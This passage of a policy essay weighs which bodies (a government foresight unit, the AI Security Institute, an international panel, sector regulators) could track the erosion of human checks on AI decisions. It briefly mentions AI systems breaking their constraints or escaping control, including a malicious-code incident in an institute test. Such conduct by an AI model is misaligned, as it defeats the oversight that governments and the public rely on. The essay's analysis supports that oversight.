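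Emergency powers would do little about people gradually handing decisions to AI, because no single moment would justify using them. A minister would need ordinary powers, such as requiring hospitals or benefit offices to keep enough trained staff to check AI decisions. Departments and regulators already have some of these powers in their own fields, but they would need a reason to use them before anything had gone wrong.

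### Three homes for the task

A foresight unit, a technical institute and an independent panel could each track human oversight, and none has everything the job requires.

| | Foresight unit | Technical institute | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or international example | Government Office for Science | AI Security Institute | *International AI Safety Report* |
| Main strength | Sees effects across departments | Tests models before release | Can criticise governments |
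| Access to company data | Little | Some, through cooperation with companies | Mostly published evidence |
| Power to make others act | None | None | None |

The Government Office for Science is best placed to notice people handing over decisions to AI. It works with every department, and its scenarios already connect AI with jobs, skills and public services. It also has experience combining scattered signs into one account. But it cannot examine unreleased models, and it relied on the AI Security Institute's help even for its scenarios. A foresight unit trying to track escapes by AI systems would depend on news reports and whatever companies chose to tell it.

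The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It could report regularly on how often models break their constraints, using the same tests each time. But it has to negotiate for access to models, which may make it hesitate to publish results that embarrass a company. Narayan describes weeks of work with AI companies and the US government, including a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland, to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

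The institute also has a stake in how incidents are counted, because the malicious-code incident happened in one of its own tests. It published an account of the incident, but someone else should decide how such cases enter the national figures. Its expertise is also in AI systems, whereas measuring how carefully a benefits office reviews decisions takes auditors and statisticians.

An independent panel would be freer to criticise everyone involved. Governments use AI themselves and want the economic growth it may bring, so they have reasons to overlook their own dependence on it. Over 100 independent experts guided the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated them, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A single government would find it hard to close such a panel the way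 Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group. But a large panel takes a long time to agree on a text, and it can only assess evidence that others have collected.

National panels are easier to stop. The Australian government dropped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts, Bello y Villarino and Fraser reported in March 2026 in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*.

None of the three bodies could have made OpenAI disclose the Medicare breach in June. A foresight unit would have read about it in the newspapers in September. A technical institute might have heard earlier if OpenAI had chosen to tell it, and an international panel could have discussed the case in its next report.

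### The case for existing regulators

Some governments doubt that they need a special body. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* argues that Australia's existing laws should remain the basis for dealing with AI, and that each regulator should handle the risks in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test systems and report its findings to the regulators.

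There is a good case for having regulators track AI oversight in their own fields. They already have legal powers and inspectors, which foresight units lack, and they know what careful work in their field looks like. A medical regulator is more likely than an AI specialist to ask whether doctors can still find adenomas without software. Much of the evidence will also be in the particular workplaces where people hand over decisions to AI.

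Each regulator sees only part of the trend towards fewer human checks. If banks, hospitals and courts all reduced their checks by a tenth, each regulator might regard the change in its own field as minor. AI agents can also move between fields within hours, which a regulator of a single field cannot do. Bello y Villarino and Fraser thought the Australian plan for AI safety amounted to little more than one bullet point.

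In July, Australian Prime Minister Albanese announced an AI office in his own department and an end to handling AI case by case, while the opposition dismissed the idea as more bureaucracy (FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026)). The Medicare breach had already happened by then, but it cannot explain the decision because the government did not yet know about it.

Britain's position in March was similar to Australia's earlier one. Narayan promised to legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. This is sensible in principle, since laws written without evidence often miss the real problem. But much of the evidence on loss of control consists of incidents that companies do not have to report to the British government. The lack of a reporting requirement is itself a gap, and it could leave ministers waiting a long time for the evidence they need to legislate.

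Regulators could still do much of the work if somebody combined their results. The AI Security Institute could measure how AI systems behave, each regulator could measure how well people check those systems, and the Government Office for Science could publish both sets of figures every quarter. An outside panel could review the definitions once a year to prevent anyone from quietly changing them when results were poor.

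The figures would then need to go to someone obliged to respond. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, is the obvious candidate because it reports directly to the head of government. Another is the Cabinet minister for resilience proposed by the Lords committee. The committee also recommended a senior official to support that minister and regular stress tests across sectors, according to UK Parliament. A taskforce may not outlast the prime minister who relies on it, so Parliament would do better to create a legal duty to publish the figures and respond to them. Each new government would then inherit that duty, as Finnish governments inherit their parliament's resolutions on the future.
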